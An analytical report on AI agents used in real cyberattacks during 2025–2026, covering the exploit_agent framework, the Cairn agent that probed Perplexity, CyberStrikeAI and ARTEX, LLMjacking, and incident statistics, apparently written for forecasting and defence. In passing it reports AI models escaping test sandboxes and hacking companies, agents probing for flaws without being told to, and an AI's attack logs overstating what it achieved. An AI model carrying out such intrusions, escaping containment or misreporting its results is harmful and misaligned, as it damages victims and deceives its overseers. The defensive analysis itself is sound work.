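The files in an open directory can also lower an estimate of autonomy, as they did in an earlier case. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (April 2026) describes a server whose owner used Claude Code and another agent, OpenClaw, to support attacks on a different known flaw. The operation scanned millions of targets and confirmed more than 900 successful exploits. From outside, it might have looked much like the PaperCut campaign, but the files showed a human operator sorting through the access, checking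 the stolen data and deciding which victims deserved more effort.

Careful attackers do not leave their servers open, so intelligence agencies and experienced criminals are probably rare among the cases found this way. These cases therefore cannot show how common autonomous operations are, or how capable the best ones have become. If attackers ask their agents to check the server's settings, the number of exposed servers could fall while attacks increase. An attacker could also plant false notes, although faking a project with working code, consistent timestamps and traces at real victims would take considerable effort.

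Another limit is that GreyNoise, Blackpoint and Hunt.io all investigated the same server. Their agreement is good evidence that the files exist and that each company read them correctly, but any falsehood in the attacker's records would affect all three accounts.

The server was of limited use as advance warning. GreyNoise knew in July that it was hostile, about eight weeks before the PaperCut attacks, and anyone who blocked its address then would have avoided some of the later traffic. But thousands of machines scan the internet for weaknesses, and this server's scans gave no sign of PaperCut or AI. The files that revealed the agents' role did not exist until the campaign had started, so they are a coincident indicator.

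The attacker began work on the PaperCut flaws on August 31, 2026, and broke into servers from that day until at least September 2. The recovered files show further work on September 3. GreyNoise had been tracking the attacker's server since early July. By September 5, Arctic Wolf had published an account of attacks that match the campaign, but it did not identify the AI. Blackpoint described the agents' role on September 9, nine days after the first break-in. GreyNoise's report was public by September 10, when eSecurity Planet's *AI-Orchestrated PaperCut Attack Compromises 440 Servers Across 48 Countries* covered it.

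## Google's exploit_agent report, November 2026

On November 16, 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported finding an AI attack system called exploit_agent on an exposed server, separate from the PaperCut attacker's. The system watches for fixes to popular web software, works out which flaws they removed, and attacks websites through those flaws. According to Google, attackers had never before automated that whole sequence. The finding appeared in Google's AI Threat Tracker, a roughly quarterly report whose four earlier editions, starting in November 2025, show what the company had and had not seen before then.

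### From a published fix to an attack

*Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes an attack framework on a staging server, a machine where attackers keep tools and stolen files. The framework was connected to several leading commercial models and others that ran locally. It continuously compared the code of popular web applications before and after each fix. When the comparison pointed to a likely flaw, a model drafted an exploit and the framework ran it without approval.

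Google expects attackers to get more from known flaws than from zero-days, at least when a model does the searching. A model looking for a zero-day may have to read a whole program that contains no usable flaw, whereas the version of a program before a security fix almost certainly contains one.

An attacker still has to act before owners install the fix. After PaperCut disclosed its flaws in August, Huntress and other security researchers used language models to build working exploits within a day. The attacker behind the AI-run PaperCut campaign didn't begin until four days after the disclosure. A system that continuously monitors for new fixes could remove most of that delay.

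The server also held scripts for guessing passwords, exploring a network after a break-in and installing webshells, which are small programs that let an intruder control a web server remotely. One script deleted webshells that rival attackers had left behind. The operator probably expected to find poorly maintained sites that others had already hacked.

### The Russian comments and the French targets

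The evidence for a Russian-speaking operator is weak. Otto reports that it rests on Russian-language comments in the code, and that Google did not name a group or a state. One comment, in a configuration file, tells the user to enter the access keys for AI services "right here, not in the chat". That sounds like advice from a coding assistant to its user, so a model may have written part of the framework. The comments would still be some evidence of a Russian-speaking operator, because assistants usually reply in the language their user writes in.

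Comments are better evidence of who wrote a tool than of who used it, because criminals often share and sell their tools. An attacker can also easily add comments in another language to mislead investigators. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) is suitably cautious in reporting that a Russian speaker may have developed the framework, operated it, or both.

Activity records on the server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. The records suggest what interested the operator, but not how the system got its targets. The operation could be autonomous whether the operator supplied a list of French sites or the system searched for sites running the software it was monitoring.

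### Evidence of real break-ins

The best public evidence that the operator got into real systems is the victims' data stored on the same server as the attack tool, since the tool alone does not prove that anyone used it successfully. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, told Information Age that the attacker had used language models to find a flaw, write the exploit and use it "to gain unauthorised access to organisations". In the same article, Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, described it more cautiously as "an attempted break-in".

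The stolen data do not show which tool obtained them. The operator could have got in with the password-guessing scripts or with an exploit someone else wrote. A log connecting one of exploit_agent's own exploits to a particular victim would settle the question. Vanderlee's statement implies that Google has such evidence, but the press accounts do not describe any.

*Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked. The press accounts also leave out the date of the first break-in, the applications attacked and the names of the commercial models. Without the number of attempts, outsiders cannot tell how often exploit_agent succeeds. Google acknowledged that some AI-generated exploits fail.

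### Whether it was the first

Otto described the operation as the first that AI ran end to end, but he quotes Google making a narrower claim, that attackers had used such tools "to fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation" for the first time. Those steps only get an attacker into a system. The server held scripts for later stages of an intrusion, but it is not publicly known whether an agent or a person ran them.

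"Discovery" also needs qualifying, because the software's makers had already found and fixed the flaws. Google wrote of "threat actors", but *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) refers to one framework, and Vanderlee spoke of a single attacker. The finding is one case, so it cannot show how common such systems are.

Google's report also discusses the PaperCut campaign of August 31, which nearly fits the same description. The only difference is that its operator intervened several times, whereas exploit_agent apparently needed no human help once it was running. Nobody has published the dates that would show which of the two came first.

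Google's claim has to be compared with several earlier ones:

- **The Claude Code espionage campaign, September 2025.** Security Today's *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign* (2025) describes AI that carried out attacks itself, but people approved the important steps.
- **JADEPUFFER, July 2026.** The agent used a documented flaw, so it did not have to work one out from a fix.
- **The campaign against Taiwanese government systems, disclosed in August 2026.** This is harder to distinguish from Google's case because it was reportedly fully autonomous too. Google's claim to be first depends on how those agents found their way in.
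- **OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July 2026.** They went further than exploit_agent by finding new flaws, but no one had told them to attack.

Google's tracker covers people and groups who attack deliberately, so it excludes accidents like OpenAI's and Google's own. *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* (Geller, 2026) reported on September 21 that the company's models had escaped from a test environment because of the same defects that had affected OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The evidence best supports the claim that exploit_agent is the first case Google has identified of a deliberate attacker automating the steps from a fix to a break-in.

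### Five reports in a year

The five editions of the tracker each reported something new, and most also named something that Google had not yet seen.

| Published | What Google had seen | What it had not seen, or could not confirm |
|---|---|---|
| November 5, 2025 | The first malware that uses a language model while it runs | Frequent use: "We are only now starting to see this type of activity" |
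| February 12, 2026 | Growing interest in agents among attackers | Agents at work: "not yet seen evidence of these capabilities being used in the wild" |
| May 11, 2026 | A zero-day exploit "that we believe was developed with AI" | An attack with that exploit, which Google "may have prevented" |
| September 8, 2026 | A credential theft that agents helped to plan, build and run in under six hours | An autonomous attack from end to end |
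| November 16, 2026 | A system that went from fix to attack without a person | The number of successful attacks, which Google did not disclose |

Google's first report listed five malware programs, marking three as "observed in operations" and two as experimental. One of the three, FRUITSHELL, merely contained text meant to get it past AI-based security tools. Another, PROMPTSTEAL, requested commands from a model and ran them on the victim's machine. Google said a Russian state group had used it against Ukraine. Its fixed prompts specified what to collect, so the model had few decisions to make.

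Between February and May, attackers went from trying out agents to using them. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a Chinese group experimenting with Hexstrike, software that connects models to hacking tools. In May, it reported that another suspected Chinese group had deployed Hexstrike and a similar framework against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. For forecasting autonomous intrusions, this change was more informative than the May report's zero-day, which drew more attention.

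### The AI-made zero-day

The zero-day came from criminals who were planning attacks on many targets at once. It let someone with a valid password bypass two-factor authentication on a popular administration tool. Google helped the tool's maker deal with the flaw, possibly before anyone had used it.

Google had "high confidence" that a model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit. Most of the published evidence is about who wrote the exploit. The script had long teaching-style comments, textbook formatting and an invented severity score, a kind of mistake models make. A person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the code.

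Google's argument that AI also found the flaw is based on the type of mistake: the programmer had built in a wrong assumption about whom to trust. Conventional scanning tools often miss such errors because nothing crashes, while models can compare what the code does with what its author seems to have intended. But human reviewers find them too, so the type of mistake makes discovery by AI more likely but doesn't prove it.

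By September, some coverage had dropped Google's hedge. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) called the May exploit "the first confirmed case" of its kind. Google had stated this only as a belief, so an analyst who gave extra weight to "confirmed" would have been updating on a journalist's choice of word.

### The credential theft in under six hours

The credential theft in the September report happened in the second quarter of 2026. According to SiliconANGLE, a criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions to set up a group of agents there. The agents scanned other systems and collected credentials. They fixed errors and changed internet addresses without an operator, and their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's own network. CyberInsider, a security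 news site, reports that the agents obtained thousands of third-party credentials.

According to SecurityBrief Asia, the attackers had already compromised the cloud system before the six hours they spent planning, building and running the campaign. Comparing that figure with the time a whole intrusion takes would therefore overstate how much the agents sped up the attack.

Google did not call the operation fully autonomous, and eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* (2026) describes the agents as working "under human direction". The operation would still qualify as an autonomous cyber operation if the agents broke into other organisations' systems, but not if they only gathered publicly exposed credentials. If they broke in, Google had reported an autonomous cyber operation two months before it announced what it called the "first".

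### How many months of warning

The series gave no warning of the Claude Code campaign, because the November 2025 report appeared about seven weeks after Anthropic discovered it. The May report appeared eight weeks before JADEPUFFER became public and 16 weeks before the PaperCut campaign, so readers who treated it as a warning had roughly two to four months to prepare. The September report was too late for both, appearing eight days after the PaperCut campaign began and at least ten weeks after the credential theft.

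*Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* (Mitchell, April 28, 2026) quotes Sandra Joyce, who runs Google's threat intelligence business. Mass attacks run entirely by agents were not yet widespread, but Joyce expected them "very, very soon". The PaperCut campaign followed about four months later. Her forecast cannot be scored because it gave no date, but her advice to install fixes quickly was right.

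The May report's main finding was partly misleading because it drew attention to AI-made zero-days, whereas JADEPUFFER, the PaperCut campaign and exploit_agent all relied on known flaws. Installing fixes faster would have protected an organisation better than spending money on detecting unknown flaws.

On October 30, 17 days before the exploit_agent announcement, Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) gave practical guidance on defending against intrusions run with ARTEX and similar agent frameworks.

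### Changes in wording

Google may have changed its test between September and November, which would partly explain the apparent jump in ten weeks. SiliconANGLE reported in September that the company had seen no fully autonomous attack pipelines in use against real targets. CyberInsider reported that it had seen none for discovering and exploiting zero-days. CyberInsider's version is probably closer to the original, since journalists more often drop a qualification than invent one. If that version is accurate, the November finding did not reverse the September statement, because exploit_agent works on flaws that already have a fix.

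Google's descriptions of the general trend are even harder to use, because almost every report makes the same statement, which doesn't help a reader tell one quarter from another. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that attackers were "moving beyond" using AI for coding and technical support. The following March, Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) said they were moving "beyond the simple use of large language models". The September report, quoted by Gizmodo, said they were moving "beyond simple prompt-based LLM interactions", and the November 2026 report said they were starting to "move beyond basic prompting".

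Google's teams also did not always agree. Mandiant, the company's incident-response unit, wrote that attackers were already using agents "with minimal human oversight". Google Threat Intelligence Group had reported no evidence of agents in use 25 days earlier.

### Commercial interests and the effort spent looking

Google sells protection against the attacks it describes. A statement issued with the November report said, "The era of autonomous attacks has arrived." In the April interview, Joyce promoted the link between Google's intelligence and Wiz, the cloud security company Google had just bought. She contrasted "a 98% accuracy rate" for one of Google's new AI tools with "a 90% false positive rate" for older methods. These are different measures, so the comparison doesn't show how much better the new tool is.

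The same interview shows that Google was putting more effort into its search. It had started using agents to monitor criminal forums, and its analysts were building others to handle more data. This alone could produce a "first". Suppose that ten systems like exploit_agent exist in every quarter and that Google has a 3% chance of finding each one. The chance that it finds at least one in a quarter is

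*1 − 0.97^10 ≈ 26%*

If better tools raise the chance for each system to 10%, the result is 65%, although attackers have not changed at all.

Under the same invented numbers, a quarter without a discovery is weak evidence that no such systems exist. An analyst who thought ten systems and none equally likely would lower the probability of ten only from 50% to 42% after Google reported finding nothing at the 3% rate. Several quiet quarters would count for less than this calculation implies, because the same blind spots persist. In one example of a blind spot, which SiliconANGLE gives from the September report, a suspected Chinese group ran open-weight models inside hacked cloud systems, where no model developer could monitor its prompts.

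CyberInsider reports that Google had earlier found another open server, with a platform called Recon that organised more than 23,800 stolen passwords, keys and other secrets. Both Recon and exploit_agent came to light because an attacker had been careless, so the date of the first discovery may depend as much on when somebody misconfigured a server as on when autonomous attacks began.

### Reasons to trust the series

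Google can draw on Mandiant's incident investigations and on what it can see of how people use Gemini. For exploit_agent, it also had the attacker's software.

The best reason to trust the series is that Google repeatedly said the threshold had not been reached. It said so in September, after two other firms had announced fully autonomous attacks and two days before Anthropic described three groups whose agents ran largely on their own. A company that only wanted alarming headlines could have declared a first of its own much sooner, so Google's earlier restraint makes its November claim more credible.

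Google's analysts also played down some of their findings. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, told Matthews that most attackers were still exploiting "known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale. According to Riley, Google found that attack frameworks running without restrictions are noisy, which makes them easier to detect for now.

Hultquist had said in September that "all threat actors are using AI in some capacity", as quoted in The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). If that is true, an attacker's use of AI is almost no evidence of autonomy. The useful parts of the series are the specific statements about what agents had and had not done.

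All public accounts of exploit_agent depend on Google's investigation, so they should count as a single source. Somebody probably built and ran a system of this kind, and its operator probably broke into some websites. It is less certain that the system carried out those break-ins by itself.

Google has not publicly dated exploit_agent's first attack, so the delay between that attack and the November report is unknown. Google described the discovery as a development of the quarter before the report. If the September statement covered all autonomous attacks, the discovery came after September 8, 2026, or shortly before it. Google published the finding on November 16, so if it made the discovery after the September report, it published within about ten weeks.

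## The attack on Perplexity and the spread of open-source attack tools

In late October and early November 2026, an AI agent tried for about two weeks to break into Perplexity, the AI search company, and failed. Files on the attacker's server suggest that the same operation stole credentials from two other companies. The agent ran on Cairn, a free program that attackers had been using since at least August. Such tools are released publicly, so a new release might be an early sign of attacks that use it.

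### Two weeks of failed attempts

*Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the attacker created a first set of accounts between October 24 and 28. These accounts sent few requests at first. On November 2, the agent began sweeping Perplexity's systems at high speed, according to Markovic's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026). The agent sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes, averaging 62 per second and peaking at more than 200. Two 15-minute bursts the next day were smaller, at about 9,300 and 12,700 requests.

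The agent was looking for cloud credentials. It tried 28,000 guessed addresses in Perplexity's programming interface and attempted to trick the company's servers into fetching internal pages that hand out such credentials. It also guessed the names of secret files in cloud storage, where logs recorded 3,681 failed lookups over 14 hours. The agent switched accounts whenever Perplexity's limits slowed it down, using more than 40 disposable accounts and about 290 proxies, which hide where a request comes from. As a result, no single account showed the whole attack. Perplexity says its controls blocked every attempt. The probing stopped within a week of the first large sweep.

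Perplexity Computer, the company's own agent product, detected the probing in the application logs and alerted the security team. This is weak evidence that the product is unusually good at detecting agents, because a simple limit on requests per second would probably also have raised an alarm on November 2. The quiet reconnaissance in late October was harder to detect, and the first alarm came five to nine days after the attacker created the first accounts.

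### Evidence that an agent chose the steps

The speed of the sweeps suggests that the agent ran scanning scripts, as the agents in the PaperCut campaign did. Its changes of approach are better evidence that a model was involved. When Perplexity blocked requests for internal addresses, the agent tried several ways of disguising them, and when one download tool stopped working, it used an automated browser. However, a script could also include such alternatives.

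Much stronger evidence came from the attacker's server, which Perplexity traced during the attack. Like the PaperCut attacker, the operator had left files open to the public, in this case more than 10,000. Cairn records what its agents have learned as "facts" and what they will try next as "intents", so the files show how the agents planned. In one campaign, a single agent created 276 follow-up tasks in 19.5 hours, about one every four minutes, and ran up to 14 at once.

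Markovic also reports that the agent called a line of attack a "dead end" in 37 conclusions. In later tasks, it returned to 19 of these and used the failure as a starting point for something new. An ordinary script can retry a failed step, but it does not record why the step failed and use that explanation to make a new plan. It is unclear whether the 276 tasks were aimed at Perplexity, so they are better evidence of how the operator's system worked than of what happened on Perplexity's network.

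A person still set the goal, and Cairn lets an operator add hints while the agents work. The Hacker News describes the agent as running almost entirely on its own.

### The two companies that lost credentials

At the first company, the agent found a working access token in the history of some published code, although somebody had deleted it from the current version. ThreatRoundup's *One Prompt, 276 Tasks* (2026) reports that exposed credentials gave the agent administrator control of a customer's workspace, and then access to internal systems and cloud credentials. At the second company, the agent reportedly broke into a demonstration environment, set up a lasting way back in, and took stored passwords and cloud keys.

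Perplexity notified both companies on November 4 but has not named them publicly, and neither has commented. If the account is right, both break-ins were autonomous cyber operations, whereas the attack on Perplexity was only an attempt. But the account relies on the agent's own logs, and Perplexity warns that the logs may overstate what happened, as Claude's reports did in the 2025 espionage campaign. The two companies could check whether the stolen keys were real, so a public statement from either would help test the account.

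The two known successes and one known failure do not establish a success rate of two in three. Perplexity found the two victims because the agent had left records of its progress against them, and the operator may have had other targets where the attack failed.

### Why attackers steal access to AI models

In all three attacks, the operator wanted credentials for Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that sells access to models from several developers. The right credentials would have let the operator use two frontier models at someone else's expense. The agent never got that access, even from the two companies it broke into.

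Security researchers call this kind of theft LLMjacking. In *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, Poireault (2026) gives three reasons attackers do it: the victim pays for the model, the attacker stays anonymous, and the attacker has no account for the model's developer to ban.

Stealing model access can save attackers a lot of money. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026), an investigation by the security company NorForge, reports that one criminal group has run more than 1,100 attack projects with Cairn. If each project used as much model time as an attempt at AISI's simulated company network, they would cost about $94,000 in total with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1,300 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Stealing access therefore makes most sense for attackers who want the best models. If open-weight models become good enough for most attacks, theft of access could decline even as the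 number of attacks grows.

Symantec, a security company, found an agent built to run on stolen access to AI models. Symantec had set up a honeypot that imitated an unprotected AI service, and in summer 2026 an attacker tried to run the agent on it. The honeypot captured the agent's full instructions, which described about 74 tools and allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval, including scanning for targets, exploiting flaws, stealing credentials and installing software that mines cryptocurrency. The agent was meant to use the hijacked model as "a reasoning engine that plans and drives the attack" on other victims.

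The honeypot never ran the attacker's tools, so Symantec's evidence shows only what the attacker intended the agent to do. The honeypot received more than 127,000 requests, but as with other decoy AI servers, that total is a poor guide to the number of agents. Symantec published its findings on October 21, at least several weeks after it captured the instructions, so other defenders could not use the findings to look for similar agents over the summer.

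Google found an intruder using a different route to the same resource. According to SecurityBrief's summary of the case, the intruder entered a company's cloud account with an exposed access token, switched on AI services there and asked for larger quotas of graphics processors, the chips that run AI models. Cybersecurity Dive reports that attackers also do the reverse, targeting companies' AI models to steal credentials and take over their cloud systems.

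Theft of model access is a promising leading indicator because an attacker has to get the access before using it on anyone else. Cloud providers are well placed to notice when a customer that has never used AI suddenly requests large amounts of it, and the account's owner will eventually see the bill. The drawback is that thieves also steal access to resell it or to do ordinary work.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 5% of people who break into cloud accounts run autonomous attacks, that 40% of them steal model access, and that 10% of the other intruders do too. The likelihood ratio is four, so seeing the theft raises the probability that an intruder runs autonomous attacks from 5% to about 17%. Evidence of what the model is doing would raise it much further. Symantec had such evidence because its honeypot received the instructions, but a company that sees only an unexpected bill does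 not have it.

Theft of AI computing capacity is, on its own, weak evidence that an agent ran an attack. In October, the security company TrendAI analysed attacks on Japanese organisations, including a campaign designed partly to obtain large amounts of this capacity cheaply. A person led that campaign for 24 days in August and September, using a language model to speed up planning and tool-building.

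### Four attack frameworks and when attackers took them up

Security firms carry out penetration tests, in which a client pays them to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. Developers have built AI frameworks to automate this work, and many publish the code for anyone to use. The table covers four of these frameworks.

| Framework | Original purpose | Release | First reported malicious use | Delay |
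|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cairn | General problem-solving | Unclear | Reported September 2026, with activity from August | Unknown |
| PentAGI | Penetration testing | Early 2025 | No clearly dated case | Unknown |
| ARTEX | Penetration testing | Unclear | Reported by October 2026 | Unknown |
| CyberStrikeAI | Penetration testing | November 2025 | Attacks on FortiGate firewalls in early 2026, reported in March | Two to three months to use, four to the report |

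The delay can be calculated with any confidence only for CyberStrikeAI. Even a known release date can mislead, because developers often upload an early version that barely works and months later add the features attackers want.

#### Cairn

Cairn's developer describes it as a general-purpose engine that searches for a path from a starting point to a goal. Zorz (2026), in *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks*, notes that it was not made specifically for penetration testing but has proved effective at it. An analyst who watched only for new hacking tools could easily have overlooked its release. (Cisco's CAIRN, a tool for hunting malware that uses AI, is unrelated.)

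Several firms have reported attacks that used Cairn, and the order of publication differs from the order of the attacks.

| Reported by | Period of activity | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Gambit Security | By September 2026 | September |
| NorForge | By October | October 19 |
| Unit 42 | August and September | November 12 |
| Amazon | From September 8 | By November 23 |
| Perplexity | October 24 to early November | December 2 |

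Gambit found Cairn on the server of a criminal who was attacking online marketplaces. That report led NorForge to search the internet for the web panels that operators use to control Cairn, and it found more than 20 probably malicious panels that were open to anyone. Fourteen appeared to belong to the Chinese-speaking group with more than 1,100 projects, which was seeking lasting access to online shops and payment systems. Many of the group's instructions seem to have come from another automated process, so a person may not have typed each target. In one project, the agents reached their goal of planting a webshell on a major American retailer's site.

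A day later, Arghire (2026) reported in *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* that at least three groups were abusing the framework.

Snorre found no obvious sign of government spying and suggested that government attackers would know how to secure their panels. Later reports described targets that fit espionage better. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) covers one campaign. EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026) reports that the campaign involved 25 operations against at least 19 organisations. The attackers gained access or retrieved data at ten of them.

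Amazon's case is the most informative about what the agents can do. Amazon found an open Cairn panel that it linked to a "Chinese-nexus" operator. The operator had given the agents a list of addresses at East Asian universities and told them to get control of a machine. At one university, the agents spent about 16 hours on a poorly protected database server without getting in. They also collected about 80 real usernames from staff pages and other public sources, then spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 username and password combinations without success.

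Eventually the agents found a zero-day (a previously unknown flaw) in an open-source program for analysing medical images. They went from mapping the program's functions to writing files on the server in about 11 minutes, and later took full control of it. The operator stepped in for one session to direct the agents into a second university's network. Earlier deliberate attacks by agents had mostly relied on known flaws, so this one is evidence that attackers' agents can find zero-days in less well-tested software. The attack began more than two months before Google announced what it believed was the first of its kind.

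#### CyberStrikeAI

In October 2026, an attacker used CyberStrikeAI mainly against Japanese organisations. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) reports that TrendAI found the evidence on one of three exposed servers. The platform divided the work among 44 agents, which handled everything from reconnaissance to data theft and report writing. Reports on at least 19 organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan, shared the same format, which suggests that the platform produced them rather than a person taking notes.

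The number of agents, 44, is a poor measure of the platform's capability because it reflects how the software divides up the work. A platform with five agents could do as much damage. TrendAI described what happened to the 19 organisations as "validation activity", meaning that the platform tested whether weaknesses were real. The figure is therefore not a count of confirmed break-ins, and it is not comparable with the 19 organisations in Unit 42's report.

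The other two servers belonged to attackers who relied less on AI. One was the person seeking cheap computing capacity, and the other was an experienced operator who ran at least six campaigns between January and October and used AI only to develop tools and scripts. TrendAI found no evidence that the three attackers were connected, and concluded that attackers were still mostly "looking for unlocked doors", but were checking many more of them at once.

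#### ARTEX and PentAGI

Attackers have used ARTEX against organisations in South Korea and Japan. By the end of October 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant had named their guidance on AI attack frameworks after it. They describe the recent intrusions as "highly-automated", which is weaker than "fully autonomous", and treat ARTEX as one of a group of similar tools. Grouping the tools makes sense for defenders, because an attacker who loses one framework can download another.

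PentAGI was available well before CyberStrikeAI and does much the same job, but no clearly dated attack has made it well known. Criminals may have used it without being caught, or they may have preferred other tools.

### Cobalt Strike and the length of the delay

Cobalt Strike, a commercial program that helps security testers imitate attackers, went on sale in 2012. A gang that stole money from cash machines in 2016 became known as Cobalt because it used the program, and by about 2020 Cobalt Strike was routine in ransomware attacks. Serious misuse of CyberStrikeAI came in early 2026, whereas a forecast based on the delay of about four years between Cobalt Strike's release and that well-known criminal campaign would have put it in late 2029.

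Price probably explains much of the difference. Cobalt Strike cost thousands of dollars a year and its maker vetted buyers, so criminals needed stolen or cracked copies. They also needed to know how to run an intrusion. CyberStrikeAI is free, and its agents supply some of that knowledge.

However, the comparison exaggerates how quickly attackers adopt new tools, because CyberStrikeAI is known for having been misused. Tools that nobody has misused yet have no completed delay to measure, and excluding them makes the average too short. PentAGI has gone well over a year and a half without a clearly dated case of misuse, so a fair average would have to allow for a delay at least that long.

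### Downloads, forum talk and tools that never appear in attacks

Download counts are a poor guide to criminal use. Villager, another AI penetration-testing tool, was downloaded roughly 10,000 times in the two months after it appeared in July 2025, but the security firm Straiker did not document an attack when it drew attention to the tool that September. Students, professional testers, defenders and automated copying services all download such tools. A serious criminal group, such as the one with 14 Cairn panels, needs to download a tool only once and can do more harm than thousands of curious users.

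Forum talk has a slightly better record, at least in one case. In September 2025, the security company Check Point reported that criminals were discussing the Hexstrike framework soon after its release, and that some claimed to be using it against newly disclosed flaws. About eight months later, in May 2026, Google reported that attackers had used Hexstrike on real targets. But forum members can easily exaggerate, and nobody has shown how often similar talk was not followed by attacks.

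There seems to be no complete count of the AI attack tools that developers have released, so the share that attackers have used is unknown. Researchers have found at least five in attackers' hands: Hexstrike, CyberStrikeAI, ARTEX, Cairn and Strix, which Gambit found alongside Cairn. If developers have released 25 such tools, those five are 20% of the total. If they have released 100, the five are 5%, close to the 6% of published software flaws that attackers have tried to exploit.

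More tools are probably being misused than are known, and the known ones tend to be those that are easy to find. Cairn's operators often left their panels open, which is how NorForge and Amazon learned what they were doing. A framework that required a password by default could be just as popular with criminals and almost never appear in a report.

New tools now appear so often that a release by itself barely changes the probability of an attack, so running copies are more informative. Anyone with access to an internet scanning service can look for the tools' control panels, and an open panel may show the targets and the operator's instructions. NorForge also found a considerable number of panels that seemed to belong to legitimate testers, so counting panels would overstate misuse. A panel with evidence of a break-in at a company that never agreed to a test is a much stronger sign of misuse.

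The first confirmed misuse of a tool is a more practical warning than its release. Gambit's report appeared about a month before the attack on Perplexity, and NorForge's appeared five days before the attacker began creating accounts there. Neither report could have identified Perplexity as a target, but both gave companies a reason to search their old code for working credentials. The agent used credentials from old code to break into one of the other victims.

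The attacker created the first accounts at Perplexity between October 24 and 28, 2026, and the probing ended within a week of the large sweep on November 2. Perplexity discovered the attack on November 2, notified the two other companies on November 4 and published its report on December 2. It therefore disclosed the attack 30 days after discovering it and up to 39 days after the first activity.

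## Incident counts and the rise in attacks in autumn 2026

If AI agents let attackers attack more targets with the same number of people, autonomous operations should eventually raise the incident totals that governments collect. In autumn 2026 the British and American authorities warned of attacks run with AI, and Japan's privacy regulator received far more breach reports than usual. Only Japan gave a number, and nobody counted autonomous operations.

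### The British and American warnings

On November 24, Britain's NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, is about attack frameworks built for security testing. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that organisations in several sectors had told the agency about incidents involving such frameworks, most often ARTEX. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, adds that some attacks caused downtime, while others gave the intruder a foothold that agents or people could use later.

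Neither account gives the number of incidents, so "marked" could mean a rise from five to fifteen or from fifty to five hundred. The NCSC also described the frameworks as noisy, which makes them easier to detect. If agents ran 10% of attacks, and defenders noticed 60% of those but only 20% of the attacks run by people, agents would account for 25% of the attacks noticed. A rise in reports of AI attacks can therefore exaggerate their share of all attacks.

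Three weeks earlier, the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, had warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws. The two statements are compatible if attackers were using AI frameworks for break-ins they would have attempted anyway, since AI-assisted attacks would then increase while the total stayed about the same.

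The FBI's December 5 warning shows that attackers were using AI to automate attacks, but not how fast these attacks were increasing. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) dates the campaigns to "at least October 2026" and says they hit several critical sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement. (A Trump administration order tells agencies to call AI "super intelligence.") The FBI did not name the attackers or the agencies they attacked (Skinner, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, 2026). The US agency CISA said that week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

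The FBI lists three signs that an intruder is an agent: fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests, and the use of credentials it has only just found. A script can do the first two and a skilled person can do the last two, so the combination is better evidence than any one sign. ARTEX's name sometimes appears in the traffic, which identifies the tool but not how closely a person was supervising it. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that people still chose the targets and supervised the attacks.

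ThreatRoundup cites 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June 1 and November 24, which is the nearest thing to a count behind the American warning. About 90% first appeared after October 8, when the code was removed from GitHub. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, and news coverage of the tool probably led curious people to install it.

### Japan's 830 reports in sixteen days

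Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission requires companies to report serious leaks of personal data within three to five days of discovering them. Its statistical note *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* ("recent trends in leaks of personal data through unauthorised access") gives these figures for 2026. The daily rates and percentages are calculated from them.

| Month of first report | Reports | Reports per day | Number of people affected still unknown |
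|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 5 (3%) |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 11 (7%) |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 15 (8%) |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 10 (5%) |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 15 (6%) |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 57 (19%) |
| October 1–16 | 830 | 51.9 | 197 (24%) |

The daily rate of reports in October was about five times September's and nine times the spring average. Chance cannot explain a jump this large, because at September's rate the PPC would have expected about 162 reports in sixteen days, give or take about 13 from random variation.

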